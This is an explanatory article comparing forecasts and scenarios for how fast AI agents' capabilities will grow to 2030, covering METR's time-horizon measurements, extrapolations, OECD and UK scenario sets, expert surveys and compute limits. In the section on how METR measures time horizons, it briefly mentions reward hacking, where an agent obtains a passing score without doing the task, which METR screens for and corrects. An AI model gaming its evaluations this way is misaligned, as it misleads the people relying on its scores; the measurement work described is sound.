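# Scenarios for the pace of AI agent capability growth to 2030

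## What these scenarios try to forecast

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools and acting with little human intervention. Since early 2025, governments, research institutes and forecasting groups have published scenarios and forecasts of how capable such agents will be by 2030. These range from agents remaining roughly as capable as they were in late 2025 to agents outperforming human experts at virtually all cognitive work, including the research that produces better AI. The documents also differ in kind, and comparing their conclusions without accounting for this is misleading.

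### Agents, and why the length of a task matters

Definitions of an agent differ more in wording than in substance. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an AI that makes plans, works through tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. It might create files, do things on the web or delegate work to other agents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents, contrasts agents with ordinary AI systems, which handle isolated tasks, often in one or a few exchanges. Agents pursue goals and can directly change the computer they run on and the services connected to it. For example, a chatbot might draft a reply to one complaint, while an agent told to clear the whole backlog of complaints has to look up each purchase, issue the refund,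 write to the customer, and notice when a step has gone wrong.

Noticing mistakes is the hard part, and it gets harder as the job gets longer. Suppose an agent performs each step correctly 99% of the time and a single error ruins the result. It will finish a ten-step task about 90% of the time and a hundred-step task about 37% of the time. Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, so this calculation overstates how often they fail, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), whose *International AI Safety Report* draws on more than 100 experts, also found that success rates fall as tasks grow longer. Length matters to users too, because someone who delegates an hour's work at a time must keep coming back to check it and give new instructions. Delegating a month's work is close to handing over a job. Researchers therefore track an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes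 at a stated success rate, usually 50%. They measure length by how long the task takes a skilled person.

Task length alone is not enough to describe an agent's ability, because some long tasks are much easier to learn than others. The result of a verifiable task, such as writing code that must pass tests, can be checked objectively, often by a machine. An open-ended task, such as making policy, has no single right answer, and success depends on judgement and context. The UK's Government Office for Science explains in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) that developers can train systems more effectively where a computer can check the output, because they get reliable feedback at scale. Ability at the two kinds of task can therefore grow at different speeds, so an agent that completes a month of programming unaided may still be unable to do a month of policy analysis.

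Agents have advanced furthest in programming. The Government Office for Science puts the 50% time horizon in software engineering at about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, and adds that the figure does not imply equal autonomy in other kinds of work. By December 2026 the best agents, working alone or in teams, often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. People may still not give them such jobs. The companion report to the Singapore Consensus, from August 2026, describes agents as a fast-growing source of risk, and these risks as a leading bottleneck to their adoption.

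### Trends, scenarios, forecasts and workshops

Four different products pass under the name of "AI forecasts", and each supports a different sort of conclusion.

An extrapolated trend continues a line through past measurements into the future. The most relevant one here comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models and introduced the time horizon measure in 2025. Extrapolation has the advantage of starting from observations rather than opinions. But, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, it assumes continuity and cannot foresee a breakthrough or a plateau. The result also depends heavily on the period chosen. They calculate that agents could carry out week-long projects by the late 2020s on the long-run trend, or as early as late 2026 or early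 2027 on the faster recent one. The trend also covers only the tasks METR tested, which Bengio and colleagues note leave out much of what makes real software work messy, including incomplete information and coordination with others.

A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, with or without a probability. Neither of the two official sets gives probabilities. The UK Government Office for Science treats likelihood as outside its scope. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) decline to assign probabilities because the uncertainty is too great. They judge the evidence insufficient to rule out any of their scenarios, which range from a plateau to systems that broadly surpass people. A set that wide will contain almost any outcome, so it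 can hardly turn out wrong as a whole. That is acceptable in a planning tool, because a ministry can still ask whether its policy on retraining, for example, would work in each future. The British scenarios leave out new UK government policy so that departments can add their own. The number and order of scenarios do not show how likely each one is. Five published scenarios do not have a 20% chance each, and the middle one is not necessarily the most likely.

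Forecasters risk being proved wrong in a way that scenario writers do not, because a forecast is a probability or numerical estimate that someone can later check against the outcome. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting and combining such judgements from selected people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results of a panel that now answers new questions every month. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the panel estimated the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any AI system would reach by the end of the year. The best figure at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes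 for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the growth that the median expert expected by the end of the year had therefore happened within three weeks of the survey opening.

Elicited forecasts have their own weaknesses, and sensitivity to wording is among the worst. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues treat this 69-year gap as evidence that a question's framing can move the answer by decades, though part of the gap may be reasonable, since full automation also requires employers to install the machines. They add that AI experts have no track record of predicting human-level AI, so nobody knows how well calibrated they are. A median can also hide disagreement. Murphy and colleagues attribute roughly half of the variation in their panel's forecasts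 to disagreement between experts, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

A conditional forecast estimates what will happen if a stated scenario comes true. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median economist expected the US economy to grow by 3.5% a year if AI progress is rapid, and economists on average gave rapid progress a 14% chance. Quoting the 3.5% without the 14% presents a conditional forecast as an unconditional one.

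A workshop finding is what a particular group of people concluded after working through a problem together. It can show how experts reason and which assumptions their advice depends on, but not how likely a scenario is. Sarma and colleagues cite wargames from 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations changed dramatically with how they defined artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI at human level across most kinds of work) and how much warning they expected. Even a workshop vote may not be about likelihood. More than 70 experts contributed to the first British scenarios in 2023, and when experts voted on a shortlist of 13, they picked the five they judged most diverse and informative.

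These products overlap, which is probably why people confuse them. Hobbs and colleagues use extrapolated trends to make their scenarios concrete. The economists' survey makes its forecasts conditional on scenarios. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes one specific trajectory of rapid gains and automated AI research (AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce better AI systems). The story comes with a separate forecast of dates, and it can be a good scenario even if that forecast is bad.

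### Gradual, continuation and rapid growth

The terms gradual, continuation and rapid sort the scenarios by how fast agent capability grows compared with the recent trend. In a gradual scenario it levels off or grows more slowly, in a continuation scenario it grows at about the same rate, and in a rapid scenario it grows faster. Several of the published labels do not compare future growth with past growth.

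The OECD names its paths by whether progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The British trajectories similarly have progress slowing, continuing or taking off. Both sets then describe what AI can do in 2030 on each path. The expert panel and the economists' survey also use the labels "moderate" and "rapid" progress, but these refer to descriptions of AI in 2030, regardless of whether the trend has held. Respondents judge which description will match the world best.

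The scales in the economists' survey and the British set do not translate cleanly into each other. On coding, the survey's "moderate" world resembles the British "slowed" trajectory. The moderate world includes AI that completes five-day coding tasks, and the slowed trajectory includes software agents that complete tasks of several days. In the British set, continued progress means tasks of a month or longer. The resemblance does not extend to other abilities. The moderate world also has AI that writes high-quality novels and robots that find their way around a home, while the British slowdown leaves AI weak at open-ended tasks and confines robots to controlled settings such as factories.

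The fastest scenarios also differ in what they require of robots. In the surveys' rapid scenario, robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. In the OECD's accelerating scenario, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks, but robots still largely lag behind people except at jobs they were built for. Someone who fully expects the OECD's scenario could therefore give the rapid scenario a low probability because of the robots alone, so the economists' 14% for the rapid scenario does not estimate the chance that AI progress accelerates in the OECD's sense.

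The scenarios also have different starting points. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, and their lowest path leaves capabilities about where they stood then. The Government Office for Science published eight months later, and even the lowest score on its capability scale means systems substantially better than those of 2026. A "slow" scenario from mid-2026 may therefore describe stronger agents than one from the year before.

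### Capability and adoption

Capability is what the best systems can do, while adoption is what people let them do and how widely. Sarma and colleagues further distinguish when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products and workflows, and when it has a measurable effect on society. They observe that a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right, because they are predicting different events.

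People disagree about how far apart those events lie. When American factories electrified, productivity across the sector took two to four decades to respond, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. The delay also varies by trade. Bengio and colleagues report that coding assistants spread widely among programmers within one to four years of release, but that a medical system that diagnoses as well as a doctor in research often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training. The British scenarios score capability and adoption separately. Two of the five, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, both score 1 out of 5 on capability, but Slow Burn scores 1 on adoption and Open Frontier about 3, and their economies look quite different as a result. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that better systems will see more use, but acknowledges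 that law, culture or scarce computing power could prevent this.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), who ran the economists' survey, found that experts disagree much more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast it will arrive. A forecast of modest economic growth is therefore poor evidence that the forecaster expects AI capabilities to be modest.

The table lists the main cases in order of publication. METR's trend and the OECD's paths concern capability, while the British scenarios and the economists' survey also cover its consequences.

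| Case | Who made it | Date | Method | Paths to 2030 | Probabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon trend | METR | March 2025, with later updates | Measurement and extrapolation | One line | No |
| *AI 2027* | Kokotajlo and co-authors | April 2025 | Narrated scenario | One main path | Not in the story; a separate forecast of dates accompanies it |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | Murphy and colleagues | First report November 2025; regular surveys since | Expert elicitation | Three: slow, moderate, rapid | Yes |
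| OECD scenarios | Hobbs and colleagues | February 2026 | Literature review, expert interviews, foresight methods, extrapolation | Four | No |
| Economists' survey | Karger and colleagues | March 2026 | Elicitation of outright and conditional forecasts | Three: moderate, rapid and a slower case | Yes |
| UK scenarios | Government Office for Science | June 2026 | Desk research, expert workshops, analysis of how uncertainties combine | Three capability trajectories, five scenarios | No |

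## The measured trend in the length of tasks agents can complete

Of the cases in the table, only METR's starts from tests of real systems. Several of the others, including the OECD's paths and the expert panel's forecasts, rely on it, so an error in METR's numbers would affect them too.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's first test suite combined three collections of software and research tasks that take people from one second to 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score.

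METR times the tasks by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current estimates. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

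METR then connects a model to a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and keeps it working step by step. After adjusting the scaffold on a small practice set, METR has the model attempt each task in the main set six times. Automatic checks and human reviewers look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the task. The reviewers then correct the scores.

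The last step turns these results into one number. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, a procedure also set out in Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. (Epoch AI is a research institute that collects data on AI progress.) The curve can be written as

p(L) = 1 / (1 + (L/h)^b)

where L is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When L equals h, the chance of success is one half. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h × 4^(−1/b). With b = 1, for example, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours.

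A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon does not have an even chance on every 12-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For someone choosing which jobs to delegate, knowing which third a job falls into may be more useful than knowing the horizon.

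### The measurements so far

Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks AI agents can complete, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They estimated a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth already showed signs of speeding up in 2024, with a doubling perhaps every four months, but there were few models to judge by.

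METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) added 73 tasks to the task suite, removed 15 and changed 53 more, many because their descriptions were confusing or their scoring was faulty. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number estimated to take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31.

The table gives some of the revised estimates, followed by the February 2026 figure from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Ajeya Cotra of METR (Cotra, 2026). The confidence intervals show how much an estimate could plausibly change if METR drew a different set of tasks and ran the models again.

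| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
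| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

(The shorter horizon given above for GPT-5 matches METR's estimate on the old task set. METR puts such differences down mainly to the change of tasks and to random variation between runs. It also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, after it had published the first five estimates, so its current figures for those models may differ.)

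Growth since 2023 has been faster than the long-run average. The doubling time since 2019 is 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months. Since 2023 it is 131 days, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, and since 2024 it is 89 days. Part of this speed-up comes from the new tasks. On the old suite, METR had found doubling times of 165 days from 2023 and 109 days from 2024. The new suite lowered the estimated task lengths for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend line between them steeper. But growth also sped up in the later years on the old suite, so the change of tasks cannot explain all of the speed-up.

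By February 2026 the suite was close to the limit of what it could measure. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, which the Government Office for Science also uses, has an interval whose upper bound is more than 12 times its lower bound. Cotra does not take the estimate literally and gives more weight to a simpler count. Of 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and 4 reliably. In May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

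METR responded in November with a new task suite, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The suite adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. It takes both figures from the news site The Information. Going from 12 hours in February to 40 hours by November would be about 1.7 doublings in nine months, or one every five months or so. But the 12-hour and 40-hour figures come from different task sets, and February's uncertainty interval is so wide that nine months of growth can't show whether the true doubling time is nearer three months or seven.

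### Extrapolating to mid-2030

If the doubling time stays constant, the horizon follows a simple formula:

h(t) = h0 × 2^(t/d)

Here h0 is the starting horizon, t is the elapsed time and d is the doubling time. If h0 is the February 2026 horizon of 12 hours and d is seven months, the horizon doubles about 7.4 times (52/7) in the 52 months to June 2030. That multiplies it by about 172, to just under 2,100 hours, or roughly one working year.

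The same calculation with the faster rates gives very different answers. A working year here is 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Period or origin | Doublings by June 2030 | 50% horizon in June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2019 to 2025 | 7.4 | 1 working year |
| 4.3 months | Since 2023, revised task set | 12.1 | 26 working years |
| 3.6 months | Reported in November 2026 | 14.4 | About 130 working years |
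| 2.9 months | Since 2024, revised task set | 17.9 | About 1,500 working years |

The starting point matters much less. With a seven-month doubling time, the two ends of the confidence interval for February 2026 give a horizon in June 2030 of between five and a half months and almost six years of work. This wide range is still much smaller than the factor of about 1,500 between the top and bottom rows of the table.

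Projected dates depend less on the assumed doubling time than projected task lengths do. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings from 12 hours. The horizon reaches that length in spring 2028 if it doubles every seven months and in early 2027 if it doubles every 2.9 months. The extrapolation is therefore more useful for estimating when agents will manage month-long software tasks than how long a task they will manage in 2030, because small differences in the rate compound over more than four years.

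### How accurate the yardstick is

The human timings are the weakest part of the measurement, because METR treats each one as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous analysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's calculation with the uncertainty in the timings included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time is more stable because an error that affects all tasks equally shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, which could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger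 people. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to rule this out.

The scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's 228 tasks, found that human time predicts fairly well how hard a task is for AI, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder. A modest gain in ability could therefore move a model's time horizon from 2 to 30 minutes, which would look like almost four doublings. Nobody knows whether difficulty also rises unusually slowly or quickly with length among tasks of several weeks, the range to which the trend must be extrapolated. The November suite does not resolve this doubt, because most of its human times are estimates, as Faisal reports.

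### Clean tasks and real work

METR's critics most often object that its tasks are unlike most jobs, and METR largely agrees. Each task comes with everything needed to do it, whereas an employee draws on earlier conversations, familiarity with the code and a sense of what the client wants. METR therefore advises comparing a two-hour task with two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer rather than by someone who knows the project. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they performed substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. METR replies that it never meant the measure to cover all work. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, including driving, but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

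The choice of tasks favours AI in another way. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, points out that every task in the original suite could be scored automatically, and that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. This method, in which a model learns by trial and error from feedback on its attempts, has produced much of the progress in coding and mathematics.

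In its November update, METR also tried to measure open-ended work. In one task, it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its researchers graded the designs and considered none of them useful, as reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR rated the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but it has too few such tasks to estimate a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the authors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

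The same week, a dispute began over how large the difference is in practice. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on the jobs its employees give them than on METR's original task suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal figures from OpenAI and Google with horizons derived from METR's trend. At an 80% success rate, the derived horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google.

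Naam estimated the long horizons in his comparison by converting the models' scores on a general index of AI ability into METR-style horizons, rather than using METR measurements, so errors in the conversion affect these ratios. Employees may also assign tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses. Even so, conversion error is unlikely to explain all of a gap this large, since OpenAI found a shortfall in its own data and METR had already found one when people judged the work.

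A forecast for 2030 depends heavily on whether the gap is growing. If it stayed constant at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, real work would follow the same curve about three years behind METR's tasks at the slow rate, and less than two years behind at a doubling time of 4.3 months. If the gap keeps widening, real work has a longer doubling time and the delay grows every year. Naam argues that it is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trend implies. Five months at one company is a short series, but more data of this kind could eventually settle the question.

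### Half the time is not reliable enough

Few employers would accept an assistant who failed at half of all assignments, and the horizon at higher success rates is much shorter. Ord suggests a simple model for estimating the difference. If an agent runs a constant risk of fatal error for each minute of human work in the task, its success rate has a half-life, meaning that it halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of just under 4 hours and a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes.

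METR does not publish a 99% horizon. It says that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and METR expects the same at higher levels. If so, the 99% horizon will reach any given task length later than the 50% horizon but grow at about the same rate. On the half-life model, the lag is about six doublings, or three and a half years at the slow rate. The 50% horizon is more relevant for work where mistakes are easy to spot and the agent can try again.

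### When a task is too long to be one task

A more basic problem with the extrapolated horizons of 26 or 1,500 working years is that hardly any single task is that long. METR counts only coherent pieces of work as single tasks. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

Cotra argues that most very long projects are easier to divide into shorter tasks than they look. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, because each action depends on what the last one revealed. But a month-long software project divides fairly well, and a project that takes several years of labour nearly always consists of parts that different people can do at once. In the extreme case, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size, with some agents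 managing and others carrying out the parts. The time horizon would then stop being informative once it reached a few weeks, which would happen well before 2030 at any of the rates above.

She doubts that it will work so neatly, because people on a long project benefit from understanding the whole, and dividing a six-month project into parts that don't need such understanding might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need instead. On that scale, a project that would take one person 26 years might count as a task of some months. The larger numbers in the extrapolation are best read as a sign that task length would no longer limit agents in software, and that other factors, such as judgement and missing context, would determine what they can do.

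### What could bend the trend before 2030

METR found that an exponential fit its measurements up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. Critics sometimes suggest an S-shaped curve, which eventually flattens. METR replies that it has seen no slowing, and that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a sound reason not to fit an S-curve, but it doesn't show that the ceiling is far away. The data alone are not enough to predict when growth will slow, so a forecast also has to consider what has been driving it.

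Growth in compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, accounts for a large part of the trend. In a 2024 report, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Epoch AI examined whether the compute in the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 operations, some 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. Electric power and the supply of chips were the tightest limits. A single site drawing 1 to 5 gigawatts could support between 10^28 and 3 × 10^29 operations, and a network of sites could support more. Chip factories could supply the equivalent of about 100 million Nvidia H100 processors for one run, enough for 9 × 10^29 operations. Data looked less restrictive, provided that developers could train on images and video as well as text. The cost would be hundreds of billions of dollars, so growth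 on this scale would also depend on whether investors were willing to pay for it.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how the time horizon would change if compute grew more slowly. In the model, the horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and better algorithms come partly from spending on compute, because researchers need it for experiments. Compute and the time horizon both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Together, these assumptions imply that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute.

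Under this formula, if the growth rate of compute halved, the doubling time would rise from seven months to fourteen. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon in June 2030 would then be about a working month instead of a working year. Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's own projection of its compute and found that agents would complete month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than if the simple trend continued. They describe their experimental support for the theory as limited.

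The model assumes that AI cannot speed up its own improvement through better software alone, and events in 2026 have cast doubt on this. In November METR reported that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast over the year to October 2026 as over the year before, and that automated AI research was probably the main reason the faster pace had lasted. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes this as evidence against the strongest claims that a shortage of compute holds research back, since the extra research labour produced a large speed-up without running into that limit. If the pace of progress can double without a matching rise in the growth of compute, the fixed proportion that Whitfill and colleagues derived from earlier years no longer holds, and their seven-year delay is probably too long.

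The evidence is limited because it comes from one company, it measures a general capability index rather than the time horizon, and Anthropic withheld most of what METR found most informative. It also does not make compute irrelevant. Davidson still thinks a shortage could slow research later. He attributes some of the recent speed-up to AI progress having become easier, for example through reinforcement learning. Such gains may not last, because a developer that has already moved much of its compute into reinforcement learning cannot repeat the move.

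The faster pace also gets harder to sustain over time, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and each further improvement then takes more work (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). If compute keeps growing only at its old rate, AI has to multiply human researchers' output by a growing factor to hold progress at its new speed. Cotra estimates that the factor needed at Anthropic today is perhaps ten, with a lot of uncertainty. Whether the doubling time in 2030 is closer to three months or fourteen depends largely on whether that factor can keep rising faster than new ideas get harder to find.

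## The OECD's four paths: stall, slow, continue, accelerate

The OECD's February 2026 working paper describes four paths that AI could take to 2030. The stall and slow paths are gradual scenarios, the continue path is a continuation scenario, and the accelerate path is a rapid scenario.

### How the OECD made them

The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures discussed a first draft of the scenarios in March 2025. The draft looked ahead to 2035 and had four levels of capability, from a plateau to "transformative advance". According to the OECD (2025) summary of the meeting, participants questioned the date because AI could advance so fast that governments would need to know about 2030. Several also found the draft too narrow because the future depends on how governments regulate AI, how widely people use it and how few companies control it. Others answered that scenarios need tight limits to be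 rigorous. The published paper follows a compromise raised at the meeting, to cover the technical abilities of the best systems first and leave deployment for later work. Hobbs and colleagues also dropped the draft's plan to assess how likely each scenario was.

They reviewed research available up to October 2025 and used standard foresight methods, such as horizon scanning (a systematic search for early signs of change) and driver mapping (working out which forces push progress along or hold it back). They also interviewed nine technical experts:

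- Yoshua Bengio, University of Montreal
- Fredrik Heintz, Linköping University
- Hiroshi Ishiguro, Osaka University
- Nick Jennings, Loughborough University
- Susan Leavy, University College Dublin
- Gopal Ramchurn, University of Southampton
- Stuart Russell, University of California, Berkeley
- Jonas Sandbrink, UK AI Security Institute
- Álvaro Soto, Pontifical Catholic University of Chile

The interviewers asked what AI would do reliably by 2030, what it would still fail at, how much human involvement it would need, and whether different abilities would improve together. They also asked when, if ever, AI working with little human input would outperform people at most relevant abilities. They didn't ask for a probability in any of the eight questions. Nobody on the list represented a company that builds leading models, so the interviews probably reflect little of what developers know about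 their unreleased systems. The expert group, which Russell co-chairs, then reviewed the scenarios.

### Nine abilities, scored from 1 to 5

Hobbs and colleagues describe AI in 2030 with the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, a trial version of a scale that compares AI with people. AI researchers, psychologists and other experts developed the scale. It covers nine abilities, each with five levels, where level 5 is roughly human performance.

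| Ability | What it covers | Late 2024 | Stall | Slow | Continue | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Understanding and producing speech and text in many languages | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | Reading social cues and responding to them, including in groups | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | Reasoning in several steps to analyse, predict and explain | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
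| Creativity | Producing valuable and surprising work on purpose, and judging its merit | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | Checking one's own reasoning and knowing what one doesn't know | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | Acquiring, storing and retrieving knowledge | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | Interpreting scenes in varied conditions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
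| Physical manipulation | Handling objects | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | Acting independently in natural surroundings | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The 2030 scores are illustrative, and the scale is so coarse that language and social interaction each score the same whether progress slows or continues. The starting scores describe AI in late 2024, but the paper uses them as the 2025 baseline for every path. METR's estimates of the software time horizon more than doubled in the six months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5. Either a gain of that size is too small to register on the scale, or nobody rescored the systems.

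The four main paths assume that the abilities keep improving at their current rates relative to one another. Each path also has two variants that drop this assumption, and two of these eight variants matter particularly for agents.

In the first path, "simple AI agents", progress mostly stalls, but developers make models better at monitoring their own work. Metacognition rises from 2 to 3, and nothing else changes. Agents then handle simple computer tasks with acceptable reliability, and more complex ones in fields with plenty of training data, such as software.

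"Forgetful AI" is a version of the continuing path in which memory and learning lag behind. The score for knowledge, learning and memory is 3 instead of 4, which also lowers problem solving from 4 to 3 and social interaction from 3 to 2. These systems work through tasks with many steps but tend to fail when they have to retain information that was not in their training data. For example, an agent might write an excellent report on its first day but not improve over six months on the job.

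The variants show that agents could improve even if general AI ability plateaus, and that rapid general progress might not produce agents that can perform a job over time.

### What agents do on each path, and the evidence

If progress stalls, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They quickly finish some tasks that take people hours, but someone has to write detailed instructions, supply the background and check the result. They also lose track of what they are doing on longer jobs. Hobbs and colleagues compare this path to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

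Some of the evidence for a stall comes from GPT-4.5, which OpenAI marketed as its largest model. It cost $150 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of output, against $10 for the older GPT-4o, yet users who compared answers did not prefer it to an updated GPT-4o. They did not prefer GPT-5 either, although it scored 99.6% on a mathematics competition where GPT-4o scored 42%. Some of the experts suggested that many users never ask for anything that difficult, so they would not notice the improvement. That makes user ratings weak evidence of a plateau. Hobbs and colleagues argue against a stall on the grounds that some new algorithmic ideas are likely by 2030, and that larger models would bring some improvement even if the returns were disappointing. A true plateau therefore probably needs an outside cause as well. Participants in the March 2025 meeting thought a plateau would likely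 involve a collapse in investment.

On the slow path, agents become useful assistants. They operate a computer, navigate the web, have limited dealings with other people on the user's behalf, and complete well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days. People still define the tasks and review important decisions. The historical parallel is antibiotics, where a rush of discoveries from the 1940s to the 1960s used up what existing methods could easily find.

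The case for a slowdown is largely about cost. Each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has used about 100 times as much compute as the one before, and investors will pay for the next only if the returns justify it. The compute used for reasoning training, which rewards models for working step by step to correct answers, had been growing about tenfold a year. Hobbs and colleagues expected it to approach the total available for training in 2026, after which it could grow only about fourfold a year. The benefits of reasoning training may also not extend beyond tasks whose answers can be checked.

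The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that continues, models could improve even if spending levels off. Spending showed no sign of levelling off. Forecasts put the capital expenditure of the five highest-spending US companies at a combined $736 billion for 2025 and 2026. This is evidence of what the companies expect, though some of the money may be for serving customers rather than training better models.

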